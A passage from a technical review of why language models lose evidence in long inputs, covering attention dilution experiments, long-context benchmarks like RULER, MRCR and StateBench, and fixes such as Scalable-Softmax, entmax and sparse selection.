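| Size of the layer's output | 47.5 | 45.4 | 43.0 | 36.9 | 30.3 |

The output shrinks by only about a third, so later layers still receive a strong signal, but it now comes from the wrong documents. Text from those documents grew from 0.28 to 0.87 of the output's length. The first token of each document, which acts as a sink, grew only from 0.21 to 0.35. (The shares do not add up to one because the vectors point in different directions.)

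The attention weights in the table come from the layer's six heads that carry the retrieval signal. Six of the other ten heads are attention sinks, which give the right document no more than an even share of attention at any size. Including them would have hidden most of the collapse.

Individual heads often ranked the right document first when the model failed to name it. With 2,500 documents, at least one of the layer's 16 heads ranked it first for 51% of questions, while the model answered 43.8% correctly. With 5,000 documents, the figures were 33% and 18.8%. With 10,000, the heads' figure fell to 8%, so this signal had mostly disappeared too. This measure is generous because it gives the layer 16 chances, and the model has no indication of which head is right. When the researchers added up the heads' scores for each document, the right one came first for only 6% of questions at 5,000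 documents, below the model's 18.8%.

A second model, trained the same way from SmolLM2-360M, failed earlier. The right document's share of the output in the corresponding layer fell from 0.64 to almost zero.

### How much of the collapse is dilution

As the number of documents grew from 500 to 10,000, the odds of attention going to the right document rather than the others fell by a factor of about 2,800. The increase in documents accounts for a factor of 20, and the remaining factor of 140 arose because the right document's scores fell relative to the others'.

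Its highest score dropped from 25.3 to 13.9. Since its keys stay almost the same at every size, the drop must come from the query. Earlier layers build that query after attending to the whole collection, so spread-out attention in those layers probably makes the later search worse. The dispersion proofs do not show how this effect passes from layer to layer.

Competition from hard distractors also increased with length in this test. The full set of 10,000 documents contained the right document and 24 hard distractors for each of 400 questions. The smaller sets contained all 400 right documents and a random selection of the rest. The largest set therefore included all 24 hard distractors for each question, while the set of 500 included an average of only about 0.25 per question.

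Gollapudi and colleagues trained a standard retriever from the same Qwen3 model on the same data. It encodes each document separately as a single vector and picks the document whose vector is closest to the question's. Its search uses no softmax over the collection, so adding documents cannot dilute attention. Its accuracy on MS MARCO still fell from 95.5% to 20.2%. Most of BlockSearch's decline on this test could therefore come from closer competition, and dilution is needed mainly to explain why its accuracy ended near zero instead of near 20%. The evidence for dilution is stronger on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia, where the retriever's accuracy fell only from 99.0% to 79.5% while BlockSearch's fell from 97.0% to 0.5%.

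Without any training for the task, Google's Gemini 3 Flash dropped from 95.0% to 16.2% accuracy on MS MARCO. Gollapudi and colleagues present this as the same collapse in an ordinary commercial model, but it is little evidence of dilution. They could not inspect the model's attention, and its accuracy stayed within about four points of the retriever's at every size. The decline does show that the task becomes very hard.

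### Repairs as a test of the diagnosis

If dilution causes the collapse, a change should restore accuracy if and only if it restores the right document's share of attention. Gollapudi and colleagues tried three changes.

They added a learned sink, a constant in the softmax's denominator that lets a head write less when all its scores are low. The sink reduces every document's weight by the same factor, so it cannot raise the right document's weight relative to the others. They also trained a version that multiplies the attention scores by a factor proportional to $\log N$, where $N$ is the number of documents. Finally, they had the model make a shortlist after layer 16. It keeps the 256 documents with the highest scores summed over heads, and the later layers attend only to those. The table shows accuracy on the largest collections, which had 10,000 documents, or about 8,600 for Natural Questions.

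| Version | MS MARCO | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned sink | 2.5% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Scores scaled with log N | 16.5% | 56.8% | 30.3% |
| Shortlist | 18.8% | 78.5% | 34.6% |
| Scaling and shortlist | 20.5% | 72.5% | 34.3% |
| Standard retriever | 20.2% | 79.5% | 39.6% |

The results fit the diagnosis. The sink hardly helped; the researchers used it only in training, but switching it on for the test as well made almost no difference. With 10,000 MS MARCO documents, scaling raised the median attention weight on the right document from 0.2% to 1.9%, and the scaled model's accuracy was 16.5%. The unchanged model had a similar weight (1.8%) and accuracy (18.8%) with 5,000 documents. Similar attention weights thus went with similar accuracy, even though the model version and the input length differed.

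The shortlist also shows that sharper or narrower attention cannot fix every error. The shortlist held 256 documents, the same number used in training, and included the right one for 96% of the MS MARCO questions. The model still identified the right document only 18.8% of the time. The remaining errors are therefore probably failures to distinguish it from similar documents, although the earlier layers had processed the full collection.

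On LIMIT, a test with questions such as "Who likes Joshua trees?", the retriever found a correct biography among 10,000 2.9% of the time. BlockSearch with scaled scores did so 1.3% of the time, and adding the shortlist raised this to 13.5%.

### Does attention become more selective?

A model could attend to a smaller proportion of a long input than of a short one if the answer depends on the same few sentences in both. Joshi, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Context Sparsity*, tested this by letting each head use only its highest-scoring tokens while the model wrote its answer. They kept either 20% or 2% of the tokens on LOFT, a set of questions about large document collections. At 2%, each head could use about 650 tokens of a 32,000-token input and 2,600 of a 128,000-token one.

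The models tolerated this about equally well at both lengths. Joshi and colleagues conclude that current models may not adapt their search to longer inputs. But a test with only two levels could miss a moderate change.

Mudarisov and colleagues found some adaptation in shorter texts. They extended passages from 256 to 2,048 tokens and tested the same final words. As the passages grew, models needed more tokens to keep their predictions nearly intact, but these made up a smaller fraction of the passage. The models often needed far fewer tokens when the researchers rescaled the remaining attention weights to sum to one again, so part of the need for more tokens was unrelated to finding information.

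How concentrated a model's attention is seems to depend more on the length of its training sequences than on the length of the current input. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026), models trained on longer sequences concentrated their attention on fewer tokens at every test length from 512 to 8,192. This suggests that models learn selectivity from long training examples instead of adjusting it to the length of each input.

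### Evidence that the model has but does not use

Models sometimes answer wrongly even though the evidence has reached the end of the network. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models a value for one key, filler text containing many decoys, and a value for a second key, then asked for the first value. When Qwen2.5-3B chose a wrong value after 256 tokens of filler, a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors, recovered the right one 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. With 512 tokens of filler, the probe's success fell to 39%, so the information had become weaker or harder to read.

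A probe can detect information that the rest of the network cannot use. Karim and colleagues therefore also copied internal activations from successful runs into failed ones, a method called *activation patching*. Activations from late attention layers tended to restore the right answer, while those from late feed-forward networks tended to damage it. With 1,024 tokens of filler, restating the correct value every 128 tokens raised the number of right answers from 0 to 399 out of 400, which shows the model could do the task when the evidence was nearby.

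*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) describes a similar late reversal. Its prompts named a player's former club and included the player's current Wikipedia page. When Qwen3-8B answered wrongly, the current club led early in the upper layers, but the former club overtook it in the last ones. *Magnifying What Matters* (2026) reports the same gap between attention and answers in models that read text as images. They attended to the right evidence almost as strongly when their answers were wrong as when they were right.

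### Weight, influence and cause

An attention weight does not measure how much a token influences the answer, because that influence also depends on value vectors and on copies passed on by other tokens. Different weights can even produce the same output. If two tokens have the same value vector, for example, swapping their weights of 30% and 10% leaves the output unchanged. Joshi and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is unavoidable whenever an input has more than $d+1$ tokens, where $d$ is the number of entries in a value vector.

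The share of a layer's output is a better measure because it includes the value vectors, but it covers only one layer, and later layers may amplify that output or leave it unused. To show that attention causes an answer, researchers have to change the attention. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) does this by switching off the heads selected by its attention-based score.

Even an intervention may not identify the cause precisely. Gollapudi and colleagues scaled the scores in all 28 layers and trained the model with the change in place. The recovery is good evidence that spread-out attention caused many of the errors, but the layer where they measured the collapse may not be where most of the damage began.

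## How deployed models score on long inputs

Most companies keep the weights of their best models private, so outside researchers cannot record the models' attention and have to judge them by their answers. Researchers mainly use five kinds of test. Each weakens the signal in a different way, so a model can get a nearly perfect score on one test and fail another on much shorter inputs.

### Five kinds of test

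A *needle in a haystack* test plants one fact in unrelated text. In the RULER collection, the fact might be that the special magic number for crimson is 1829661, and the model has to give crimson's number. The signal is weak only because the fact is a small part of the input, such as 20 tokens in a million, or 0.002%. The margin should be wide because the question repeats the fact's wording and nothing in the text contradicts the fact.

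OpenAI-MRCR tests whether a model can find the right passage among near-identical competing ones. The input is a long artificial conversation in which a user keeps asking for short pieces of writing. The last request might be to repeat the second poem about tapirs word for word. In the eight-needle version, the conversation contains eight poems answering the same request, so the model must use their order to pick the right one. A head that attended equally to the eight poems and ignored everything else would give the right one only an eighth of its attention. The score is the average similarity between the model's text and the correct text.

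GraphWalks fills the input with links between meaningless names, such as a1 → b7 and b7 → c3. In its breadth-first search task, the model might have to list every name exactly two steps from a1. The question is only indirectly linked to the evidence, because it doesn't include b7, and the model must find b7 before it can look for b7's links. In the easier "parents" task, the model lists the names that link directly to a given name. The F1 score combines the share of listed names that are correct with the share of correct names that the model listed. If a model lists eight names, six of them correct, and the full answer has ten, these shares are 75% and 60%, and F1 is 67%.

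*StateBench*, which the research institute Ai2 released in November 2026, tests whether a model can follow changes in a text. It gives the example of a mystery novel in which John gives Mary the knife just before a murder. Earlier passages that put the knife in John's hands are competing text. They were true when they appeared, and only their place in the story shows they are out of date.

The last kind of test uses questions about real documents. RULER places a Wikipedia paragraph among many others and poses a question the paragraph answers, such as what causes precipitation to fall (gravity). Such questions can combine all three sources of weakness in uncontrolled proportions.

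In *HELMET*, Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024) objected that developers often tested models on planted facts or an arbitrary selection of tasks, although it was unclear whether these reflected real uses. In *HELM Long Context*, Mai and Attia (2025) tried to make models comparable with a public leaderboard of five tasks: two document question-answering tasks from RULER, a multiple-choice task and a summarisation task from ∞Bench, and OpenAI-MRCR.

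### Two older findings

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues showed in "Lost in the Middle" that models' accuracy depended on where the evidence was in the input. They gave models a question and a set of Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied the position of that passage. With 20 passages, about 4,000 tokens, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 76% of questions correctly when the right passage came first, 63% when it came last and 54% when it was in the middle. It answered 56% correctly without any passages, so the passages did not help when the answer was in the middle.

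Dilution alone cannot produce this pattern, because the softmax treats all positions alike and the number of tokens was the same each time. The pattern probably also depends on position encoding, the causal mask or biases learned in training.

The effect of position has since become much smaller on simple searches. Chroma's 2025 study found no notable effect. OpenAI now reports an average of 100.0% on eight-needle MRCR at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, which rules out a dip in the middle of the input on that task.

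RULER (Hsieh et al., 2024) compared models' usable context length with their advertised length. A length counted as usable if a model's average score over 13 tasks stayed above 85.6%, the score of the older Llama 2 7B at 4,000 tokens. Of 17 models with advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens, only about half passed at 32,000. GPT-4, advertised at 128,000 tokens, passed up to 64,000.

Usable length has grown a lot since then, but it still depends on the task. The threshold was also arbitrary. A model that scored 86% at every length would pass at all of them, while one that fell from 99% to 85% would fail once it reached 85%, even if it scored higher at most lengths.

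### Chroma's experiments

"Context Rot", which Chroma published in July 2025, tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. Chroma sells a database for finding relevant passages, so it benefits if models handle long inputs badly. The researchers kept the question and the planted fact simple, lengthened the surrounding text, and changed one other feature at a time.

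The first experiment varied how closely the question resembled the planted sentence. Scores fell faster with length when the resemblance was weaker, as the margin argument predicts and as NoLiMa found with its indirect questions.

They then added distractors. If the question was about the best writing tip from a college classmate, a distractor might give the best tip from a college professor. Adding one distractor lowered scores, and adding four lowered them further. Some distractors lowered scores much more than others.

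In the third change, Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding essays. Models did better with the shuffled text than with the intact essays, which is surprising because a planted sentence interrupts the argument of a coherent essay and might be expected to stand out more there. Both versions had the same number of tokens, so the number of tokens in the softmax cannot by itself explain the difference. Chroma offered no established explanation.

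Placing the fact at 11 different points in the text made no notable difference. This does not directly contradict "Lost in the Middle", because that paper tested older models, and one encyclopedia passage among others is harder to recognise than a planted sentence.

Chroma also tested models on questions about past chats. Models did better with about 300 tokens of relevant conversation than with the full history of about 113,000 tokens. This test is closer to everyday use, but the full history adds both length and similar conversations, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

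### Scores at 256,000 and a million tokens

OpenAI publishes eight-needle MRCR results for two ranges of input length. The GraphWalks figures below come from Agentpedia, a secondary site that summarises Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Another secondary site, jc-aiwiki, lists the same breadth-first figures at a million tokens.

| Test | Model | Shorter inputs | Longer inputs | Drop |
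|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR, eight needles (256K–512K and 512K–1M) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% | 17.7 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% | 3.7 |
| GraphWalks, breadth-first (256K and 1M) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9% | 68.1% | 17.8 |
| | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1% | 79.4% | 11.7 |

Most of the decline on MRCR disappeared between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. In the longer range, the shortfall from a perfect score fell from 26.2 points to 3.7, or by about 86%. The developer and blogger Simon Willison suggested that OpenAI may have overcome a lasting difficulty with long inputs. His reading is fair for the task of picking out one of several near-copies by its order.

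The Claude comparison shows slower progress, but on a different test. Mythos also belongs to a more capable line of models than Opus, so the gain does not measure how much one generation improved on the last.

Mythos 5's results also show that the number of search steps matters, as well as length. On the parents task at a million tokens, it scored 97.5%, 18 points above its breadth-first score at the same length. It found names that appear in the question almost perfectly, and most of the loss came with the extra steps. If a breadth-first search misses a link at the first step, it also misses every name that can be reached only through that link.

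Anthropic has since stopped reporting a curve of this kind. The long-context sections of its *System Cards* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) each list only one test, ProgramBench. The model receives a working program and its documentation, without the source code, and must write new code that behaves the same way. The original programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite.

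Claude Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden checks on 166 such tasks, compared with 86.3% for Fable 5 and 85.4% for Opus 5. Anthropic considers this a strong measure of long-context coding because the tasks use up to the full million-token window and resemble practical use. But the score is a single average over tasks that differ in both length and difficulty, so it doesn't show whether the model did worse at 900,000 tokens than at 100,000. If it did, the reason might be that the larger programs were harder to rebuild.

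The two companies' results therefore can't be compared. OpenAI lists four Claude and Gemini models beside its own but gives no MRCR scores for them.

### Following changes

StateBench, described in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), comes closest to holding everything but the task constant. The researchers generate a list of updates to 2 to 16 variables, then rewrite it at lower levels of difficulty, keeping the updates in the same places. Each list has 8 to 64,000 updates, and the model must give the final value of every variable.

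The researchers tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

| Level | Typical update | What the answer depends on | Result for the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | x is 4 (always the same value) | Any line that sets the variable | Strong |
| Aperiodic | x is now 7 | The last line that sets it | Strong |
| Soluble | x goes up by 5 | All the increases since x was last set | Down to chance at 10,000 to 64,000 tokens |
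| General finite | x and y swap values | The chain of swaps behind each value | Down to chance at 10,000 to 64,000 tokens |

The aperiodic level is a demanding test of competing text. With 4,000 updates to 16 variables, each variable is given an average of 250 values, and all but the last are out of date. Unlike in Liu's experiment with contradictory codes, the order of the values determines which one is right. The strong results suggest that leading models can handle many contradictions if the text contains a clear rule for resolving them. However, a model that simply favours recent text will tend to follow this particular rule.

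The failures at the two harder levels have little to do with weak signals. The median *sensitivity*, the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could affect the final result, was 0.08 at the two easier levels and about 0.75 at the two harder ones. When three-quarters of the steps matter, the model has to process most lines correctly rather than find a few relevant ones, so even a tiny error rate can ruin the result, as in counting hundreds of reviews.

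Length is not the main difficulty either, since 64,000 tokens is a small part of a million-token window and the same models succeed at the easier levels. Real programs can also require this kind of tracking. In short Python programs from a test of code understanding, measured sensitivity clustered at both very low and very high values.

The transformer design may contribute to the failures. The researchers trained models with 275 million parameters on lists of 8 to 256 updates and tested them on up to 64,000. At the three easier levels, transformers with rotary position encoding generalised to lists about ten times longer than those in training, but did worse on longer ones. The transformers did not fully learn the swaps even at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet, which updates a fixed-size memory at each token instead of attending to all earlier tokens, generalised perfectly at the three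 easier levels.

However, the researchers prove that an idealised transformer, with perfectly sharp attention and numerical precision that grows with the input, can solve every soluble problem at any length. The commercial models' unreliable performance on soluble problems therefore does not show that the task is impossible for attention.

### The same problem in different words

StateBench presents each problem in six forms, including code, instructions for filling in a spreadsheet, and RULER's magic numbers. Small pretrained models did far better with magic numbers than with spreadsheets. At the r-trivial level, they were close to perfect with magic numbers but close to chance with spreadsheets.

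In a blog post, Foma (2026) repeated this comparison with 76 r-trivial problems and three public models. Each problem had five possible answers, so guessing would score 20%.

| Model | Magic numbers | Computer code | Spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 85% | 76% | 25% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 97% | 93% | 42% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 100% | 100% | 88% |

The easiest form was the longest, with a median of 1,024 tokens compared with 544 for the spreadsheet form. The facts and correct answers were the same, so the wording affected performance more than nearly doubling the length did. The smallest model solved 47 problems as magic numbers that it failed as spreadsheet instructions, and solved only one as spreadsheet instructions that it failed as magic numbers. A sentence containing the phrase "special magic number" is easy to recognise, and models may have seen many such tests in training.

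The effect shrank quickly with model size, and all three models are far smaller than commercial ones. Still, the effect is a reason to be cautious about scores from a single format, because a model that finds magic numbers in a million tokens could have more trouble with a ledger of the same length.

### Preferences and company records

Out-of-date information also causes errors in more natural settings. *HorizonBench* (Li et al., 2026) tests whether models keep up with a user's changing preferences over a long history. When a model was wrong about a preference that had changed, it chose the user's original preference more than a third of the time. This happened whether or not the user had stated the change explicitly. It also happened across input lengths, so dilution is unlikely to explain it. Li and colleagues conclude that tracking changes is the main obstacle to long-term personalisation.

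Updates in StateBench's aperiodic level are explicit, which may explain why the strong results there seem to conflict with this finding. A line saying that x is now 7 names the variable and gives its new value. Someone who used to order steak and now asks for vegan recipes has changed a preference without saying so, which makes the link indirect.

For *CorporateBench*, Labutov (2026) generated the internal documents of four fictional companies with between 12 and 10,000 employees. The largest collections have more than 230,000 documents. Each collection describes a consistent world that changes over time, so the right answers are known. Five models did worse as the collections approached realistic sizes. Larger companies also have more projects, more people in similar jobs and more superseded plans, so the decline could come from any of these as well as from length.

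### Why a score does not identify the cause

Most of these tests change in more than one way as they get longer. A longer MRCR conversation has the same eight poems about tapirs but more poems about other animals and more essays about tapirs. A longer GraphWalks list has more links that could be mistaken for the right ones. Few published scores for commercial models come from tests that keep the number of similar items fixed, as the padding experiments did.

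Reasoning effort also varies. OpenAI reports the best score a model achieved at any effort setting, and according to jc-aiwiki, the Mythos 5 results come from the maximum setting, averaged over five trials. Someone using a lower effort setting may get worse results, and the published averages don't show how much worse.

An average also doesn't show how errors are spread across texts. GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% could mean that the model got a few words wrong in nearly every text it copied, or that it got about one text in 25 completely wrong. A few wrong words would hardly matter to someone looking for a clause in a contract, but a completely wrong text could be serious.

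Products can also work around the problem. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes when its context window fills up and search earlier windows for requirements or test results that the notes left out. OpenAI introduced this because repeated summaries can lose details, such as why an earlier fix failed. An exact text search does not use attention over the whole history, so success in such a tool is weak evidence of how well the model would find the same detail by reading.

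The cause of an improvement is just as hard to identify. Sharper attention, more training on long conversations and longer reasoning could each have raised GPT-6 Astra's MRCR score, and OpenAI does not say which did. The cause of a decline can be equally unclear, as it was when Gemini 3 Flash's document retrieval score fell.

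## What happens when the attention mechanism is changed

Changing how a model turns attention scores into weights directly tests dilution, because a model that missed an answer due to dilution should find it when the evidence gets more weight. Researchers have tried making softmax sharper, giving most tokens a weight of exactly zero, and leaving most tokens out before the softmax. Others leave attention unchanged and shorten the input.

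### Sharpening attention when it spreads out

*Adaptive temperature*, proposed by Veličković and colleagues, sharpens a head's attention only when it is spread out. The method computes the ordinary attention weights and their entropy $H$, divides the scores by a temperature $\theta$ that depends on $H$, and applies softmax again. Because $\theta$ never exceeds one, the method can sharpen attention but not flatten it.

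To choose $\theta$, they collected inputs on which their small maximum-finding network did not give the largest item the highest score. For each input they found the temperature that gave this item the most weight. Extreme sharpening would put all the weight on the wrong item, so the best temperature is a compromise. They then fitted a curve to the results:

$$\frac{1}{\theta}\approx -1.791+4.917H-2.3H^2+0.481H^3-0.037H^4$$

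At $H=2$, the entropy of attention split evenly among about seven tokens, the formula multiplies the scores by 2.1. The multiplier never gets much larger than that, so the scores stay bounded and the dispersion theorem still applies. The multiplier also falls again at high entropy, and the sharpening stops once attention is as spread out as an even split among a few hundred tokens.

On the maximum-finding task, accuracy improved most at 1,024 items, and even there the gain was modest. At 16,384 items, accuracy rose only from 12.4% to 14.0%. This small gain is only weak evidence against dilution, because the formula may hardly sharpen attention with that many items.

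The second test was CLRS-Text, a set of 30 algorithms, such as sorting methods, written out as text. Adding the formula to a trained Gemma 2B did not work well, partly because a number often spans several tokens, so a head should not focus on just one. Veličković and colleagues then used the formula in every head while training the model further on these tasks. The resulting model did better on nearly all 30 algorithms than one trained further with ordinary softmax. The exceptions included Heapsort and bubble sort, whose inputs take up much of the context window. The researchers suspect that these inputs were longer than those used to fit the curve. They call the method ad hoc and recommend more research on designs that rely less on softmax.

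### Scaling helps only above a certain margin

*Scalable-Softmax*, introduced by Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, adjusts to the length of the input instead of the entropy. It multiplies every score by $s\log T$, where $s$ is a number that each head learns. Since $e^{\log T}=T$, the weights become

$$\alpha_j=\frac{T^{\,s z_j}}{\sum_{l=1}^{T}T^{\,s z_l}}$$

Suppose the evidence scores $\Delta$ above each of the other $T-1$ tokens. Its weight is then

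$$\alpha=\frac{1}{1+(T-1)\,T^{-s\Delta}}\approx\frac{1}{1+T^{\,1-s\Delta}}$$

If the margin $\Delta$ is larger than $1/s$, the exponent $1-s\Delta$ is negative and the weight rises towards one as the input grows. If the margin is smaller, the weight still falls towards zero, but more slowly than with softmax. The table uses $s=0.43$, so the threshold margin is 2.3.

| Margin | Softmax, 1,000 tokens | Softmax, 1,000,000 tokens | Scalable-Softmax, 1,000 tokens | Scalable-Softmax, 1,000,000 tokens |
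|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 0.0007% | 28% | 13% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 0.002% | 88% | 98% |
| 5 | 13% | 0.015% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Nakanishi chose a logarithm based on an experiment in which a model with 162 million parameters learned a separate multiplier for each input length up to 1,024 tokens. After training, the multipliers closely followed a logarithmic curve. The theory of critical scaling gives the same growth rate.

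Nakanishi then trained models on 1,024-token texts and tested them on texts of up to 20,000 tokens. Models with Scalable-Softmax still predicted text well at about ten times the training length and found hidden items with reasonable accuracy. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because Nakanishi changed the rotary position encoding before testing without retraining the models, which made the standard model worse even on short texts. Part of the difference therefore comes from how well each model tolerated the changed encoding.

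Scalable-Softmax works less well when added after training. For this case, Nakanishi set $s$ to 0.168 to keep attention about as sharp as before at typical training lengths. This makes the threshold a margin of about 6, which many heads may not reach. The resulting model had trouble with short texts. A model that switched to Scalable-Softmax for the last eighth of its training did almost as well as one that used it from the start.

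*TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant of Scalable-Softmax in an open model that makes predictions from tables. In a small test, the model had to classify 20 points by attending to the one labelled example near them, while the number of examples from other classes grew to 15,000. Without scaling, attention spread out and accuracy collapsed. With ordinary Scalable-Softmax, accuracy also got much worse at the largest sizes. It stayed at 100% with a version whose multiplier depends on the query as well as the length. Only the number of competing examples changed, so this is fairly clean evidence that dilution can cause errors and that sharper attention can prevent them.

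Scaling attention scores only widens the existing gaps between them, so it does not help when a distractor outscores the evidence. It also cannot fully compensate when the evidence's own score falls, as it did in BlockSearch. A larger improvement would require raising the evidence's score, for example by retraining the queries on the current input.

### Weights of exactly zero

Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, replace softmax with *alpha-entmax*, which gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. Writing its parameter alpha as $a$, to avoid confusion with the attention weight $\alpha_j$, the formula is

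$$\alpha_j=\big[(a-1)z_j-\tau\big]_+^{1/(a-1)}$$

The brackets with a plus sign turn negative numbers into zero, and $\tau$ is a threshold that makes the weights add up to one. As $a$ approaches 1, the function becomes softmax. Vasylenko and colleagues use $a=1.5$, which makes the weight $[z_j/2-\tau]_+^2$.

In the earlier example, "The code is 7391 ?", the scores were 0, 1, 0, 3 and 0. The threshold is 0.5, so "7391" gets a weight of $(1.5-0.5)^2=100\%$ and every other token gets zero. Adding 1,000 tokens with a score of 0 does not change these weights, whereas with softmax the weight of "7391" falls from 78% to 2%.

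When $a=1.5$, the formula gives all the attention to evidence with a margin of at least 2, at any length. Evidence with a smaller margin $g$ always keeps at least $(g/2)^2$ of the attention. A margin of 1 therefore guarantees the evidence 25% of the attention even among a million tokens, while softmax could leave it with 0.0003%.

Entmax helps much less when wrong tokens score almost as high as the right one. In the email thread example, twelve wrong rent figures each score half a point below the right one. Softmax gives the right figure 12% of the attention. Entmax gives it 25%, which still leaves three-quarters on wrong figures.

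A fixed threshold can also discard too much. Longer inputs tend to have a wider range of scores, so more of the useful tokens may fall below the threshold. The adaptive version, *ASEntmax*, therefore multiplies the scores by

$$\delta+\beta(\log T)^{\gamma}$$

before applying entmax. Each head computes $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from the current token, so it can sharpen its attention on longer inputs or, with a negative $\gamma$, soften it. When the researchers let the heads of a small language model learn their own multipliers, the heads developed very different patterns, and a simple logarithm fitted many of them poorly.

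The models had 420 million parameters, were trained on 2,048-token texts, and were tested on two of RULER's hidden-item tasks. They all used the same position scheme, in which half the attention heads use no position information and the other half give more weight to nearby tokens.

| Attention | Easier task, 4K | 8K | 16K | Harder task, 4K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 94.2% | 11.4% | 0.8% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
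| Entmax | 89.0% | 21.6% | 1.2% | 64.8% | 7.2% |
| Scalable-Softmax | 99.2% | 92.0% | 75.2% | 64.4% | 14.8% |
| ASEntmax | 100.0% | 99.8% | 97.4% | 83.2% | 25.4% |

On the easier task at 16,000 tokens, letting the model ignore tokens by giving them zero attention weight made almost no difference on its own. Scaling helped a great deal, and combining the two helped most. None of the four methods did well on the harder task at four times the training length, where even ASEntmax succeeded only a quarter of the time.

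The ranking was different for ordinary text prediction, which is evidently a different skill from finding a hidden item. On scientific papers of 16,000 tokens, entmax had a perplexity of 10.07, close to ASEntmax at 10.01 and better than Scalable-Softmax at 12.31.

In an artificial task, models trained on inputs of 64 tokens had to look up values by their keys. At 65,000 tokens, accuracy was 95.3% with ASEntmax, 26.7% with Scalable-Softmax and 3.0% with softmax. But softmax was still 97.8% accurate at 4,096 tokens, so with a suitable position scheme, dilution did little harm on this task until inputs were well over 64 times longer than in training. On sorting, every method failed at eight times the training length.

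### Selecting text before attending to it

Entmax still scores every token with the full attention mechanism, which takes a lot of computation for long inputs. Many recent models instead use a method that needs less computation to choose a small part of the input, and attend only to that part. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes one such design in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its report on a family of open-weight models that accept a million tokens. The numbers below come from *StreamIndex* (2026), which analyses the selection step.

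1. The model merges the keys and values of every four tokens into one compressed entry, using learned weights.
2. A small scoring network, the *indexer*, compares the current token with every earlier entry.
3. The model keeps the 512 or 1,024 entries with the highest scores, depending on the version.
4. It applies ordinary attention to these entries and to the most recent tokens, which it leaves uncompressed.

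An input of a million tokens yields 250,000 entries, so keeping 512 discards 99.8% of them, which reduces dilution. In the worst case, the evidence needs a margin of 6.2 to get half the attention among 512 entries, compared with 12.4 among 250,000. But the indexer must first rank the evidence in its top 512.

Only some of the layers select text in this way. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), the smaller version, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, has 41 layers that can attend to distant text, and 21 of them use the indexer. The other 20 compress every 128 tokens into one entry and attend to all the entries, or about 7,800 for a million tokens. The model therefore still receives text that the indexer does not select, but in much less detail.

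DeepSeek adopted this design to save computation. At a million tokens, the larger version needs 27% as much computation per token as the company's previous model and 10% as much memory for keys and values. DeepSeek reports strong results on long inputs, but the new models also differ from their predecessors in size and training, so these results do not show whether selection reduces errors from dilution. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) continues this approach with a hierarchical indexer.

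*Recursive Sparse Attention* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes a better-controlled comparison, training versions of Qwen3-4B with different attention mechanisms on the same texts of up to 32,000 tokens. Its own design, RecSA, arranges the input as a tree in which every 16 tokens share a summary, every 16 summaries share a higher-level summary, and so on. The model scores the top-level summaries, opens the best 256, scores the entries below them, and repeats this until it reaches individual tokens. The summaries it doesn't open also enter the softmax, so no part of the input is left out completely. RecSA also numbers positions within each list of candidates, so the model never encounters a distance longer than those in training.

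The table shows average scores on RULER's 13 tasks. All three versions keep distances within the trained range. The second uses an indexer like DeepSeek's and attends to as many entries as RecSA does, which is about 1.2% of the input at a million tokens.

| Attention | 32K | 131K | 524K | 1M | 2M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 94.6 | 78.5 | 58.0 | 40.0 | 27.6 |
| Selection with an indexer | 95.2 | 77.5 | 55.2 | 36.8 | 22.6 |
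| RecSA | 94.7 | 83.3 | 69.7 | 60.5 | 49.3 |

The indexer version did slightly worse than full attention at every length beyond 32,000 tokens. It should have done much better if the number of tokens in the softmax were the main problem. With YaRN, another method of handling long distances, the indexer version did better than full attention, but both had nearly failed by a million tokens.

Two further experiments suggest that the quality of the selection matters more than the number of tokens in the softmax. In the first, the researchers removed part of the network that computes the summaries' keys. The model selected as many entries as before, but its average score fell by 3.3 points at 131,000 tokens and by 23.4 at a million. In the second, they let the trained model open 512 summaries at each level instead of 256. The score rose at every length up to a million tokens, even though nearly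 twice as many entries shared the attention. Leaving out useful text apparently harmed this model more than including extra text did.

RecSA's average also hides large differences between tasks. At a million tokens, RecSA scored 95.0 on tracing variable assignments but only 6.2 on the hardest task with many similar keys. Each task had 16 examples at this length, so a score of 6.2 means RecSA got one right.

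### What selection throws away

With softmax, evidence that ranks low still gets a small weight, which later layers may be able to use. If a selector discards the evidence, that layer gets nothing from it. Fan and Tan (2026), in *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention*, measure this loss as the share of the full attention weight that falls on discarded tokens. If this share is $r$, the weights of the remaining tokens are multiplied by $1/(1-r)$.

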